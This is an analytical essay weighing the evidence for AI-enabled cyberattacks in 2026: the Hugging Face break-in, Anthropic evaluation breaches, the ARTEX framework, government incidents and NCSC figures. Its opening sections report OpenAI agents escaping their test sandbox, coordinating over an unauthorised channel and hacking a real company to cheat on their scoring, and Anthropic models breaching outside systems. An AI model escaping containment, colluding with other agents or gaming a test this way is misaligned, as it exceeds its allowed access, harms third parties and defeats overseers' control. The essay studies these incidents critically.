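Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that somebody had broken into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and took information from Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the test.

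METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers, which differs somewhat from OpenAI's first explanation.

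This is the strongest evidence that the ability exists outside the tests. Unlike Zero Energy, which AISI built for an exercise, the target was a real system whose owner wanted to keep intruders out. The case does not fit the advertising theory well, because the victim went public before OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its agents. Hugging Face would also have been a strange partner in a campaign to exaggerate AI's powers, since its chief executive had publicised the small-model experiment that critics used in April to play down Mythos.

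The break-in is much weaker evidence of how often such an attack would work. One success against one company doesn't establish a success rate, and few criminals could run 700 agents with a frontier developer's computing power.

The agents could reach a real company because they were poorly contained. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, some weeks before the break-in OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI discovered this only after the cheating caused an outage. It then fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.

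The agents needed both ability and an improperly sealed environment to get into Hugging Face. What they did after escaping is the better evidence of their ability. The escape itself also took some skill, but it is more evidence about OpenAI's precautions.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

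These breaches show that the models' skills worked on systems outside the exercise. They don't necessarily show that the models were disobedient, because a model told to attack a test network and accidentally connected to the internet may reach a real target while doing more or less what its testers asked. Calculating a rate from the four incidents would require knowing how many evaluation runs had a route to the internet and how well the targets were protected.

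In all these cases, it is unusually clear what would have happened without AI. As far as anyone knows, no human attacker was about to break into Hugging Face that weekend by other means, so without the agents there would have been no break-in, and AI added whatever harm there was. That harm looks modest compared with a major criminal attack, and AI also reduced it a little. Hugging Face reported that AI helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

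### A "marked rise" since September

Britain's NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had described incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". This software lets an AI model run ordinary security tools, read the results and decide what to try next. It is usually meant to help organisations test their own defences.

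The most prominent framework was ARTEX. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that its developer released it in July 2026 and later stopped publishing the code, but copies were already circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) cites an FBI notice that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August.

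The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools the agents operated gave a typical attacker no new capability. Sceptics can fairly quote both statements, but in the same post the NCSC credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability".

The statements are compatible because an attacker can do more damage with old techniques by using them faster and more often. The NCSC described the agents as quick, exhaustive and cheap to run at scale. The agents mostly attacked easy targets such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

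Of the factors in the earlier accounting of harm, AI here mainly raises the number of attempts. Suppose a person attacks 10 organisations a week and gets into 5% of them, which is one break-in every two weeks. An automated system that attacks 1,000 a week and gets into only 1% of them achieves ten break-ins a week, twenty times as many. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how AI can add harm without adding a new capability.

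However, the rise is poor evidence about frontier models. The NCSC said the attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. Martin doesn't tie the rise to any particular model, and ARTEX came out only weeks before the rise began. Much of the change could therefore come from better software around existing models, as with GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows. In that case, the attacks would be just as real, but restricting the newest models would do little to stop them.

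One detail does loosely match the tests. The NCSC found the agents' activity noisy and easy to detect, as Irregular's evasion scores would suggest, though the attackers were probably using different models from those Irregular tested. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

The published accounts don't quantify the rise, and part of it could come from defenders getting better at recognizing AI attacks. Once they know what ARTEX looks like in their records, they will attribute attacks to AI that they would have blamed on an ordinary script in the spring. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks have described much the same pattern as the NCSC. Their agreement makes an outright mistake unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the effect of better recognition, because defenders everywhere learned to look for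 these tools at about the same time.

### Attacks on governments

Three governments or institutions blamed AI for attacks on their systems in the autumn of 2026. The authorities confirmed that each attack happened, but the evidence of AI's role varies widely.

The best evidence comes from an attack on the European Commission. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October, confirmed it four days later and said nothing publicly until 19 November, when the news site Politico reported it. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, then told reporters that the investigation had confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" using a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified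 it as ARTEX. The Associated Press's *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026) says this was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool.

The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* reports that the attack disrupted several internal applications, mainly for human resources, for around ten days. Some of the disruption came from the Commission taking applications offline as a precaution. Regnier said the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole". That wording left open the possibility of a smaller breach, but Infosecurity Magazine's report omits "as a whole", which makes his statement sound more reassuring than it was.

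Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an incident on Thursday 26 November and confirmed two days later that it was a deliberate attempt to access its systems, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The following Monday, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it.

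His office was more careful, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) adds that the government did not say which agency made the assessment, or whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly warns readers not to treat the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed is a weak clue, because attackers have used ordinary automated scripts for decades. Payments continued and the department found no evidence that customers' data was lost, but its online services were still down on 1 December.

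Canada suffered the largest confirmed loss of data. A breach of its export permit system affected about 125,000 documents and roughly 4,600 people and organisations, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026). Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* reports that nearly 3,500 of the more than 5,700 permits submitted in 2025 were in the munitions category.

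Canada's evidence of AI involvement is the weakest of the three. Officials said several weeks of unauthorised activity on government networks "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools, but they have not explained why they think so. Their statement covers a series of incidents, so it doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the permit breach.

None of these governments has a stake in Anthropic's share price. But a government that has just lost control of its systems has a reason to blame AI, because being beaten by a powerful new technology is less embarrassing than leaving a known weakness unfixed. The NCSC says basic good practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Burnham also used the attack to support his case for international rules on human control of AI. These are reasons to wait for the technical findings, but not to assume the officials are wrong.

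Some incidents are discussed alongside AI-powered attacks without any published evidence that AI was involved. Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI* mentions attacks on European supermarkets right after the NCSC's warning about AI-powered attacks on infrastructure. In those incidents, refrigerators warmed up in hundreds of French shops in October and dozens of Belgian ones in November. The Brussels Times reports that nobody has confirmed a link between the two or conclusively established the cause of the Belgian failures.

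### Counting the attacks

The NCSC's annual figures show the change in serious cyberattacks overall, whether or not they involved AI. In the year to 31 August 2026, the centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, according to ITPro. It gave support in 337 cases, or 18%, and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that the centre handled 429 incidents the year before, nearly half of them nationally significant.

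On these figures, the NCSC handled about a fifth fewer incidents during a year in which models' hacking scores rose quickly, and nationally significant incidents fell from around 200 to 80. This counts against any claim that AI had already caused a wave of serious attacks on Britain by the summer of 2026. The comparison would be misleading if the NCSC had changed its categories or become more selective about which victims it helped. More importantly, the year ended just before the "marked rise" began, so we can't tell from these figures whether total attacks rose along with the AI-assisted ones.

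The same review supports the view that AI has mostly exposed old problems. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that the NCSC had observed no use of AI in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the centre's head, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The rise the centre described three weeks later is early support for that forecast.

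Other large numbers in this debate are less useful than they look:

- The NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) blames states for all of them, but Horne put the states' share over the past year at three-quarters, which would be about 150. The article gives no share for AI.
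- The EU's cybersecurity agency analysed nearly 5,000 incidents from the year to June 2025 and called AI tools a defining element of cybercrime. EUobserver's *Criminals using AI to industrialise cyberattacks in EU* (2025) doesn't report how many of the incidents involved them.
- The security company Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running frameworks of the ARTEX type. This counts installations, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. Another company, Censys, found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX itself, and only about 10% were on machines that also ran common attack tools.
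- Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 carries 37 labels of the GTG type, as listed in the malware catalogue Malpedia. The espionage report had one, but it described a single case, so this is not a rise from one to 37.

The argument needs figures over time for the number of serious attacks and the share that involved AI, but none of these sources gives both. If both rose, AI would be a likely cause of the increase, whereas if only the share rose, attackers would mostly be replacing other tools with AI. The NCSC's next annual review should be more informative, since it will cover the twelve months from September 2026.

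### Biological misuse

Biology has no comparable record. The CSIS primer bases its account of the danger on trials and laboratory research, and describes no case of someone using a model to make or release a pathogen.

In research published in August 2026, scientists used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, or about 5%. So AI can contribute to real biological design, not only answer test questions. But the work took expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is poor evidence that a beginner could do anything similar.

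A lack of known biological attacks would also be weak evidence of safety, because deliberate attacks are rare with or without AI. If there were normally one serious attempt every ten years and AI doubled that rate, the chance of a year with no attempts would fall only from about 90% to about 82%. A year without attempts would therefore be only slight evidence that AI had not doubled the rate. Hacking is so common that a doubling would soon be visible in any consistent count.

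Failed or abandoned attempts might never become public either. Developers can look for suspicious requests on their own services, but they can miss gaps in their filters, as Anthropic did. Nobody can monitor what people ask an open-weight model on their own computers. For biology, the uplift trials are still better evidence than the public record of incidents.

### What each incident supports

The best evidence of these capabilities comes from the developers' own accidents, because we know which model was involved and what it did. The largest data loss happened in Canada, but AI's role is least clear in that case.

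| Incident | Evidence of real ability | Evidence that AI added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Moderate, mostly on Anthropic's word | Weak, since spies might have attacked the same targets anyway |
| Hugging Face break-in | Strong | Strong, but the cause was a developer's poor containment |
| Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Fairly strong, from the company's own admission | Fairly strong, with the same qualification |
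| Rise in attacks reported by the NCSC | Fairly strong for agents using old techniques | Moderate, with no published measure of its size |
| European Commission | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Weak until the findings are public | Weak |
| Canadian export permits | Weak | Weak, although the breach itself was serious |
| Supermarket refrigeration | None | None |
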